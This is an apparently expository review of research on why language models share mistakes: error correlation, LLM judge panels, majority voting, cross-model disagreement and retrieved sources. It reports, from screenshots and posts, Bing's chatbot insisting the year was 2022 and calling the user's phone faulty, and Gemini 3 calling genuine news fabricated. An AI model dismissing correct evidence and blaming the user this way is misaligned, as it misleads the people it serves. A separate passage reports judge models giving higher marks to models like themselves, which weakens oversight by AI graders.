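The 60 percent figure covers only the questions both models get wrong. The second model is often right where the first is wrong, so it repeats less than 60 percent of the first one's mistakes. Suppose two models are each right on 80 percent of questions and are both wrong on 12 percent. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those, they share a wrong answer on 7.2 percent of all questions. The second model then agrees with 90 percent of the first one's right answers and 36 percent of its wrong ones, so its agreement has a likelihood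 ratio of 2.5. If their wrong answers matched only a third of the time, the ratio would be 4.5.

### Which models err alike

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how features of a pair of models affect its match rate. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. For two HELM models from different developers, the regression predicts a match rate of 60 percent if both have average accuracy and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

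Models with different names may be the same model underneath. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the HELM questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

As with self-consistent errors, faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend, because two models that both answer correctly would be counted as making the same mistake. Suppose the key is wrong on 3 percent of questions and that, when both models really are wrong, they give the same answer half the time. Two weak models that are both marked wrong on the same 30 percent of questions would have a measured match rate of 55 percent. Two strong models that are both marked wrong on the same 10 percent would have a rate of 65 percent, because faulty keys account for a larger share of their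 apparent errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that uses all the questions and corrects for accuracy. Their measure, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If the models put average probabilities a₁ and a₂ on the right option, and every question has n options, expected agreement is

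a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1).

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. For two models that are right 70 percent of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03, or 0.52. If they actually agree on 76 percent of the questions, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. Two models that are right 90 percent of the time would have to agree on about 91 percent to reach the same κ.

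Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Average κ rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Since κ also counts shared successes, two models could have a high κ just because they find the same questions easy. But similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains much of the trend. Their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two results are not fully independent, and faulty answer keys could have inflated both.

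Shared errors also make it less reliable for a developer to ask a second model whether an answer is right. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without seeing the reference answers. After controlling for accuracy, they found that each model still gave higher marks to models that resembled it. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

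### Polling five models

If models make the same mistakes, pooling their samples should help less than the jury theorem predicts. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Consensus is Not Verification* with five open models from three families: Gemma-3-4B, two sizes of GPT-oss, and two sizes of Qwen3. They drew 25 samples per question from each model, giving 125 votes per question, and compared five ways of choosing an answer.

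1. Majority vote takes the most common answer.
2. Highest confidence takes the answer from the response that states the most confidence.
3. Confidence-weighted voting counts each vote in proportion to its stated confidence.
4. Prediction-weighted voting gives more weight to answers that the models expect to be popular.
5. The "surprisingly popular" rule takes the answer that gets more votes than the models predicted.

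The last rule can recover the truth from an informed minority. Suppose that 80 percent of a group wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95 percent of the group to agree. The other 20 percent know that it is Harrisburg, but expect 80 percent to say Philadelphia. On average, the group predicts that 92 percent will say Philadelphia. Only 80 percent do, so the rule picks Harrisburg.

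No rule consistently beat a single sample across the four sets of yes-or-no or true-or-false questions. These covered reading comprehension (BoolQ), common sense, forecasts of events after the models' training, and expert questions from the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark. The surprisingly popular rule works only when a minority knows the truth and expects to be outvoted, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found such a minority among the models. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at predicting whether their own answers were right.

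The tests were too small to rule out useful gains. Three of the sets had only 100 questions each and the fourth had 35, so the 95 percent intervals extend roughly 8 to 10 points either side of a typical BoolQ score. On BoolQ, voting among 25 samples from the same model raised GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 74 to 80 percent and Qwen3-32B's from 75 to 77 percent, but didn't change the accuracy of the other three models.

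Voting was also especially unlikely to help on two of the sets. One asked about events that happened after all the models were trained, and voting can't supply information that none of the models has. The other, Humanity's Last Exam, excludes questions that leading models could answer, which leaves those that models tend to get wrong together. On its 35 yes-or-no questions, the majority answer among a model's samples was right only 9 to 29 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips.

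Results on the MATH benchmark are harder to attribute to tempting options, because its problems aren't multiple choice. When several models got a problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53 percent of the time. Two models are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance, but they might make the same calculation error, or the reference answer might be wrong.

### What a panel of judges is worth

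Developers often use panels of models to grade other models' work, and two studies from 2026 used Kish's correction to calculate how many independent votes such panels are worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation between two models was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones.

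All nine models were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. They were unanimous on 319 pairs, so they all gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. The share of questions on which every model in a panel gives the same wrong answer is the panel's shared-error floor, which is 2.9 percent here. A rule that uses only these votes cannot distinguish such questions from those that all the models answer correctly.

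Unanimity was still evidence that the panel was right. The panel's majority was right on 720 pairs and wrong on 280. The models were unanimous on 40 percent of the pairs the majority got right and 10 percent of those it got wrong, a likelihood ratio of 3.9. Unanimity therefore raised the odds that the majority was right from 2.6:1 to 10:1, and about one unanimous answer in eleven was wrong. Kohli calculates that if the nine models had erred independently, only about one unanimous answer in 5,000 would have been wrong.

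Choosing models from different companies reduced error correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for pairs in the same family to 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The panel scored 72.0 percent, barely above its best member's 71.8. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer needs checked answers to know which member is best.

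Some of these shared errors may be disagreements about definitions. The models labeled pairs as contradictions more readily than people did, which accounted for about half of the wrong labels on the pairs that all nine missed. If the models are applying a looser standard for contradiction, they would share fewer errors on questions with factual answers. Ambiguous sentences explain less, because on the pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine votes were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

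In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses. They used five small open models with two styles of prompt each, and found that the resulting ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The study also tested six frontier models (the most capable available), including one panel drawn from three companies.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number of votes |
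|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli: the same nine with chain of thought | 9 | 0.46 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

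As with repeated samples, the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be. On the same 400 pairs of responses, the majority of the ten open judges was right 60 percent of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 together were right 93 percent.

These three frontier models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. But each was wrong on only about 8 percent of the pairs, so a few wrong labels could have a large effect. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong and the models' errors were otherwise independent, their error correlation would still be about 0.35. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping labels at random hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the open models, which made so many real errors that a few false ones would make little difference. Checking by hand the pairs that all three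 frontier models got wrong would show how many of their shared errors are real.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Models also make the same mistakes on questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

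Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above the average for all 15, which was 74.5 percent. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help because it doesn't beat the best model, but a developer who didn't know which model was best would have done better with the vote than with a model picked at random. Fifteen models with that average accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 98 percent by majority vote, so shared errors removed much of the potential gain.

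At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but if 15 models each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7 percent. The figure is therefore no evidence that the models collectively know the answers, which is how Manrique and colleagues interpret it.

All 15 models missed the same five questions, and few of these errors look like false beliefs about the law. One question depended on a document the models hadn't seen, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point legal scholars dispute. On the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more specific one. A panel of models can therefore share an error because of the question's wording, and a user who asks the same question in plain words might get the right answer.

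The models also grouped more by ability than by company. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This grouping used plain agreement, without the correction for accuracy that Goel and colleagues apply. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the grouping is weaker evidence of shared errors than the 87 percent figure.

### Where shared mistakes come from

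Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models can agree when there is no correct answer. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to several models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected from how frequently each model picks each letter, and 1 when they always agree. Several pairs scored above 0, and the highest score was 0.35. If both models in that pair chose the four letters equally often, they would have matched on about 51 percent of the strings, compared with 25 percent by chance.

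Kappa subtracts the agreement expected from a shared preference for one letter, so something in the strings must have led both models towards the same choice. The test therefore shows that models can agree because they respond to a prompt in similar ways, without sharing any knowledge of an answer.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the agreement to similar architectures and shared inductive biases (the tendencies that shape how a model generalizes). The test doesn't separate these from the effects of training data, since models trained on similar text could learn similar habits for choosing a letter. A simpler possible explanation is that the models tend to repeat a letter they have just seen. About three-quarters of random strings of this length contain a capital A, B, C or D, if they draw evenly on the printable characters of a standard keyboard, so two models with this tendency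 would often agree. The test also doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions has the same cause, because a model can answer those partly from what it learned about the subject in training.

Later training may also make models' errors more correlated. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models tuned to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small open models further with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, their average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This kind of training doesn't seem enough on its own to produce the high correlations among frontier models, though the experiment used small models and only a light form of training.

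In 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT insisted there was a seahorse emoji, although none has ever existed. When Futurism asked Claude Sonnet 4, it also answered yes, then produced a unicorn and a wave instead of a seahorse. Anyone who took this agreement between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as confirmation would have been misled. In cases like this, it can be hard to tell whether the models learned the same false claim from shared training data or made the same wrong inference.

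In a blog post quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Theia Vogel suggests two explanations for why models wrongly believe there is a seahorse emoji. Many people also misremember one, so the models may have picked up the belief from what those people wrote. Or the models may have inferred it, since so many other sea animals have an emoji that a seahorse would be a reasonable guess. In that case, two models could make the same mistake even if they had no training texts in common, as long as both sets of texts showed the same pattern.

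Some models avoided the mistake. Google's AI Mode gave Futurism the right answer, and heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* reports that Gemini and Meta AI did too, so a panel that included these models would have exposed the error. But heise online adds that Gemini and Meta AI also had information about the blog post on the subject, so they may have been right because they found a correction on the web, not because their training differed.

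## Where agreement between different models does help

Another model can expose a mistake only if it avoids making the same one, as Gemini and Meta AI did with the seahorse emoji. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found that on some mathematics problems, when one model keeps repeating an error, other models avoid it often enough for their answers to correct it. The paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its figures need checking before anyone generalises from them.

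In the main experiment, Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.8. Three models from other developers (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) each solved the problem once without seeing those solutions. The software chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most answers from the other three, using Qwen's most common answer only to break ties. Self-consistency chose from the same 12 candidates, so neither method could return an answer that Qwen hadn't produced. The last column shows how often at least one candidate was right.

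| Benchmark | Problems | Self-consistency | Other models' answers | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

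The 20-point gain on AIME-2024 amounts to six problems. Qwen's candidates included a right answer for 17 of the 30 problems, and using the other models' answers to choose among them selected it every time. The gain on OlympiadBench is smaller in percentage points but amounts to nearly 50 problems, while the gain on GPQA is only five questions and isn't statistically significant. When Qwen scored its own candidates from 0 to 10 instead, it did worse than self-consistency on five of the seven benchmarks and about the same on the other two.

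### Better models or different ones

The other models might have helped only because they were better at mathematics than Qwen. Liu repeated the experiment with DeepSeek writing the candidates. Self-consistency then scored 63.3 percent on AIME-2024, so DeepSeek was clearly stronger than Qwen on these problems. Using the other models' answers raised the score to 83.3 percent, again a gain of six problems.

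Liu compared panels of the same size and average accuracy to separate the effect of using different models from the effect of using more accurate ones. Some panels took several samples from a single model, and others took one answer from each of several models. On AIME-2024, the mixed panels did better than the single-model panels by 13.3 points with two members, 16.7 with three and 12.5 with four. On AIME-2025 and GPQA, the mixed panels' difference from the single-model panels ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points.

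The result for two members is odd. When they agree, the vote returns their shared answer, and when they differ, there is a tie. If ties are broken at random, a vote of two is exactly as accurate as its members are on average, whether they come from one model or two. The 13.3 points must therefore come from how ties were broken, from members that weren't quite matched, or from chance in a set of 30 problems. Liu's formula for a panel's accuracy counts a tie as correct whenever the right answer is among those tied. If the measurements did the same, ties would also account for part of the gain with three and four members.

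The differences in error correlation are smaller. Averaged over five benchmarks, the correlation was 0.68 for samples from one model, 0.52 for three Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 for models from different companies. On three of the five benchmarks, the Qwen models had a slightly lower correlation than the models from different companies, so most of the reduction came from using more than one model, even within the same family. By Kish's formula, four votes are equivalent to 1.3 independent votes at a correlation of 0.68 and 1.7 at 0.47.

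That improvement seems too small to explain the gains on AIME-2024. But the result of a vote also depends on whether models that get the same question wrong give the same wrong answer, which error correlation doesn't measure.

### When all four models give the same wrong answer

Liu describes a panel by its members' average accuracy (a), their error correlation (ρ), and the chance (s) that a model which gets a question wrong gives the wrong answer that other models also tend to give.

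In Liu's model of a panel, each question has its own probability that a model will get it right. This probability varies from question to question around the average a, and ρ determines how widely. On any one question, the models are right or wrong independently. A wrong model gives the shared wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives one that no other model gives. The shared-error floor for M models is then

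sᴹ × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)], where k = 1/ρ − 1.

For four models with a = 0.7, ρ = 0.3 and s = 0.5, k is 2.33 and (1 − a)k is 0.7, so the four fractions are 0.30, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.69. The first model is wrong 30 percent of the time. When it is wrong, the second is wrong 51 percent of the time. When both are wrong, the third is wrong 62 percent of the time, and when all three are wrong, the fourth is wrong 69 percent of the time. All four are wrong on 6.6 percent of questions. They all give the shared answer in one-sixteenth of those cases, so the floor is about 0.4 percent.

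If the errors were independent, the floor would be 0.05 percent. If the panel were one model copied four times, ρ and s would both be 1 and the floor would be 30 percent.

The formula allows for only one shared wrong answer, but some questions have several tempting ones, so Liu also measured how wrong answers were divided among up to six alternatives. With this change, the predicted floors differed from the measured ones by 0.9 percentage points on average. This is a fairly easy test, since the formula's three inputs come from the same answers whose floor it predicts.

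### The measured floors

In these measurements, the four models answered directly, without a pool of candidates. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for unanimity, calculated from Liu's figures.

| Benchmark | Vote right | Unanimous | Right when unanimous | Shared-error floor | Likelihood ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% | – |
| AIME-2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% | – |
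| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% | 10 |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% | 4.5 |
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% | 1.8 |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% | 5.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% | 2.8 |

Liu concludes that blind spots are mostly specific to each model in mathematics and partly shared in science. The table supports this only in part. On the two AIME sets together, the panel was unanimous on 16 problems and right on all of them, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. OlympiadBench is also mathematics, yet its floor is higher than that of GPQA, which covers science.

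On GSM8K the floor is low mainly because the models make few mistakes. In about half the cases where the vote was wrong, all four models had given the same wrong answer, so unanimity has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. Errors in the answer key could again be part of the reason.

Liu also tried the method on code, where two programs agree if they produce the same outputs on a shared set of inputs. The four models' programs agreed on 147 of 164 tasks. Of those, 95 percent passed the tests, compared with 53 percent of the other 17, which gives agreement a likelihood ratio of about 2.

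### Why the GPQA scores are so low

The panel scored only 37 percent on GPQA, where guessing would score about 25 percent. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the panel's members, got 63 percent right in Ding's small check.

Liu reports grading GPQA by matching option letters. But the published prompt contains only the problem and a request for a final answer, and the unanimous errors the paper describes are free-text answers. In one, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1900 kJ/mol and the key gives 11.44 kJ/g, the same quantity per gram. The models probably never saw the options, which might have shown the unit.

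Two of the six unanimous answers marked wrong were right, but the grader failed to match them, as with "1, 2, and 4" for "1, 2, 4". Correcting these two grades lowers the floor from 3.0 to 2.0 percent and raises the share of unanimous answers that are right from 77 to 85 percent. The grader may also have missed right answers where the models weren't unanimous, because different wording could make two matching answers look different.

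When Liu replaced the panel with Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the GPQA score stayed at 35.9 percent, although Qwen's candidates included a right answer to 53 percent of the questions. On AIME-2024, where answers are whole numbers and easy to match, both panels found every right candidate. The GPQA figures are therefore poor evidence about graduate science and are not directly comparable with Ding's.

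The MMLU-Pro figures may have a similar problem. On 51 percent of the questions, none of Qwen's 12 candidates was graded as correct. Liu attributes the 14 percent floor to the ten-option format, arguing that it forces wrong answers to coincide, but wrong answers have more room to differ with ten options than with four. A grading fault could also have raised the floor.

### Yes-or-no questions and open ones

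Voting helped on Liu's mathematics problems, but the polling study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no consistent gain. Question format explains part of the difference. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that are wrong must agree, and s is 1. On an open question, models can give different wrong answers.

In the example with a = 0.7, all four models are right on 40 percent of questions when ρ is 0.3, and on 24 percent when their errors are independent. Dividing the share of questions that all four get right by the floor gives the odds that a unanimous answer is right. The odds for a single model's answer are 2.3 to 1.

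| Chance that a wrong model gives the shared answer | Errors independent | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| s = 0.5 | 474 to 1 | 97 to 1 |
| s = 0.9 | 45 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| s = 1 (yes or no) | 30 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

With the same accuracy and error correlation, unanimity counts for about 16 times as much on an open question with s = 0.5 as on a yes-or-no question. A majority vote of three such models would also raise accuracy on yes-or-no questions only from 70 to 73 percent, a gain too small for the polling study's tests to detect.

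Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider a panel of models that answer two-answer questions with independent errors. A unanimous panel of K models, each right with probability p, is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ), which gives the 30 to 1 in the last row. They also calculate that in a panel of 20 models that are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two should dissent from the rest on 61 percent of questions.

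Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for a real panel splitting less often than expected. Easy questions and unequal models can also cause a deficit, but any that remains after allowing for them is evidence of shared errors. A developer could therefore get some warning from the pattern of votes before relying on unanimity, though allowing for easy questions requires some idea of how accurate the models are on each question.

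The format is probably not the whole explanation, because wrong answers can also cluster on open questions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 samples on each of 128 problems from each of two mathematics sets, AIME and MATH, and looked at the problems where the most common answer was wrong. That answer accounted for 20 to 63 percent of the wrong samples on AIME and 65 to 87 percent on MATH, depending on the model. These are repeated samples from one model, and choosing problems where a wrong answer won the vote favours concentrated errors. Even so, wrong answers on MATH scatter much less than the open format allows.

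Liu's figures can't be used to rank the benchmarks by how much wrong answers scatter, though they appear to fit the explanation even worse. The most common wrong answer to a question made up 94 percent of the wrong answers on GSM8K, 78 percent on MATH-500, 75 percent on MMLU-Pro and 49 percent on GPQA. This share runs high when errors are rare, because if only one of the models gets a question wrong, its answer makes up 100 percent of the wrong answers.

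An open format lets wrong answers scatter, but whether they do depends on the questions. AIME problems are hard and have many places to go wrong, which may be why both the largest gain and the most reliable unanimity appeared there. A problem with one tempting mistake can behave almost like a yes-or-no question, as the row for s = 0.9 shows. Multiple-choice questions can also behave this way, as the ones on Colombian law did.

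The studies also use different baselines for voting. Liu compares a panel with repeated samples from one of its members, while Manrique and colleagues compare it with the best model they tested. Liu acknowledges that a vote may not beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. On AIME-2024, removing either Qwen or DeepSeek from the four-model panel raised its accuracy from 70 to 77 percent, while removing either Claude or Kimi lowered it to 50 percent.

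In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) combined the answers of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in two ways. A majority vote scored 3.5 points below the best of the three models, but a small trained network scored 4.6 points above it. The network used how the answers agreed, the quality of the reasoning and each model's record. It needed about 3,200 questions with known answers for training and validation, and the test had only 800 questions.

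### Checking one model's confident answer

A panel can be better at choosing the best answer than at judging a particular answer, or the reverse. Liu found that on AIME-2024, a model's agreement with itself separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between models did, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUROC. However, each signal was tested on its own panel's answers, so the errors to be detected were different. With 30 problems, the difference in AUROC could also be chance.

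Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, ran a comparison closer to what a developer needs. They kept the answers fixed and tested which signal best detected the wrong ones. The first signal was the average difference in meaning between a model's own samples. The second was how much more the model's answers differed from other models' answers than from one another, and they added the two together.

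Suppose a model answers G12D every time it is asked about sotorasib, while three of four other models answer G12C and the fourth answers G12D. If the difference between two answers is 0 when they match and 1 when they don't, the first signal is 0 and the second is 0.75. If the first model had answered G12C every time, the first signal would still be 0, but the second would be 0.25.

The difference among the model's own answers cancels out of the sum, leaving only the average difference between its answers and those of the other models. Self-agreement still affects the sum, because a model whose answers vary will match the others less often.

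The tests used five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. Each method drew ten samples per question, either all from one model or two from each of the five. Average AUROC rose on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.14 on CoQA. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58, still close to chance, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

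Even among the 5 percent of answers with the highest self-agreement, Hamidieh and colleagues found that wrong answers differed from other models' answers significantly more than right ones did. To save money, some earlier methods consult a second model only when the first model's samples disagree, so they never check these errors.

The method can also flag a right answer as doubtful. If only one model gets an obscure fact right, the others will disagree with it. Cross-model disagreement was most informative on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. It worked poorly for summaries, because two good summaries of an article can differ a lot. Gains were also small on TruthfulQA. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but shared misconceptions, which are the benchmark's subject, could be another reason.

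When models disagree, a developer can compare their reasoning instead of counting votes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merge the steps that several solutions share and find where the solutions diverge. Another model then compares the next few steps on each side and chooses between them. With small models, this method beat majority voting by an average of 3.2 points across four ways of organising the models and four benchmarks. On GSM8K problems where the majority was wrong but some solution was right, it recovered the right answer 65 percent of the time. The method can't catch a mistake that every solution makes, because there are no differing steps to compare.

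Even models with different training can make the same mistake if they read the same bad evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama decide the outcomes of prediction markets from documents found by a search. Each model was right about 82 percent of the time, so a majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. The actual vote was less accurate than that. The models often failed on the same questions, with error correlations from 0.53 to 0.69, typically because the retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

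## Sampling answers from retrieved documents

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes Karpathy's post that the model "refused to believe me". According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), he showed the model news articles, images and screenshots of search results, and it called them fabricated. He had forgotten to turn on its search tool. Once he turned it on, the model found current headlines and accepted the date. Both reports rest on Karpathy's account.

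Sampling would probably not have settled the argument. A model's training text ends months before anyone uses the model, so without a clock or a search tool its samples will tend to agree on a year that has passed. Rewording the question doesn't add the missing information, and other companies' models have similar gaps. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one user reports that an earlier Gemini model made the same mistake in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, but gave the right date on the ordinary website. Another user says the model has tools for looking things up there.

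A chatbot connected to a search engine can still get a simple fact wrong and defend its mistake. In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was built into the search engine, where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing in Blackpool, England. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, describes the exchange from screenshots. The chatbot said the film was due on December 16, 2022, and added, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022." It then claimed to be very confident that the year was 2022, and suggested that the user's phone, which showed 2023, was malfunctioning. When Fortune showed Microsoft these replies, a spokesperson said the company expected mistakes during the preview.

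### What a document adds

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents, puts the most relevant passages into the prompt, and has the model answer from them. The remedies discussed so far all rely on what some model learned in training. A retrieved passage can contain facts that no model learned, and its errors need not match the model's. If a model has firmly but wrongly learned that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, it will usually still answer G12D when the question is reworded, but the drug's official label lists the correct target, G12C.

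This advantage disappears when the search returns the same faulty page that taught the model its mistake. The model may also be less likely to notice the error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when it matches an answer they already find plausible. Tests that plant an arbitrary wrong answer in a document can therefore miss the most dangerous case, where the model already finds the wrong answer plausible.

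Retrieval also doesn't make repeated samples independent. Ten answers generated from the same passage are like the votes of Dietrich and List's jurors, who all hear the same evidence. Sampling can vary how the model interprets the passage, but not the passage itself.

### Ten samples over one source or five

Suppose a question has two possible answers, G12C and G12D, which are equally likely at the start. Each source has the right answer 80 percent of the time. The model gives a source's answer in 95 percent of samples and the other answer in the rest.

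If ten samples based on one source all give G12C, the source almost certainly gives G12C too. The likelihood ratio for G12C is then 0.8/0.2, or 4. A single sample would have given 0.77/0.23, or 3.3, so the other nine only removed the doubt about whether the model read the source correctly.

Now suppose the developer draws two samples from each of five sources that gathered their information separately. Both samples from a source are G12C 72 percent of the time if that is the right answer (0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.05²), and 18 percent of the time if it isn't. Each source therefore has a ratio of 3.96, and if all ten samples are G12C, the combined ratio is 3.96⁵, or about 970.

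| Ten matching samples drawn from | Odds that the answer is right |
|---|---|
| One source | 4 to 1 |
| Five pages that copy one source | 4 to 1 |
| Five independent sources | 970 to 1 |
| Five sources that share a misconception on 2% of questions | 16 to 1 |

In the last row, all five sources state the wrong answer on 2 percent of questions and are independent on the rest. This overlap lowers the odds from 970 to 16, about what two fully independent sources would give.

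Independent sources are useful even when they disagree. If both samples from three of the five sources give G12C and both samples from the other two give G12D, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of G12C, the same as when all ten samples come from one source and give G12C.

### Pages that copy one another

Several search results can easily have one origin. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles for pairs from different outlets with nearly the same wording. Their software found such a copy for 18.9 percent of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because their sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and left out many articles' copies. In a separate test, language models reworded 600 articles, and the software linked none of them to the originals.

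They labeled 150 of the detected pairs with the help of an AI assistant. Of these, 52 came from news-agency stories, 40 from sharing between outlets with the same owner, and 22 from other syndicated material. Eight reproduced a press release or statement, and one came from an aggregator. The other 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

Metales and colleagues then tested whether models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote false claims about invented people so that the models could not answer from memory. They showed the models each claim in one or more reports, then asked whether it was true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted. The copies came from three invented outlets unless the column is labeled otherwise, and the note identified all the reports as reprints of one wire story.

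| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies with note | Three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models accepted far more claims when three outlets carried the same text, and the note about a common source made no significant difference. Llama accepted none of the claims when one outlet had published all three copies, so it was responding to the number of outlets and not to repetition alone. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, which is reasonable, since the reports were the only evidence they had.

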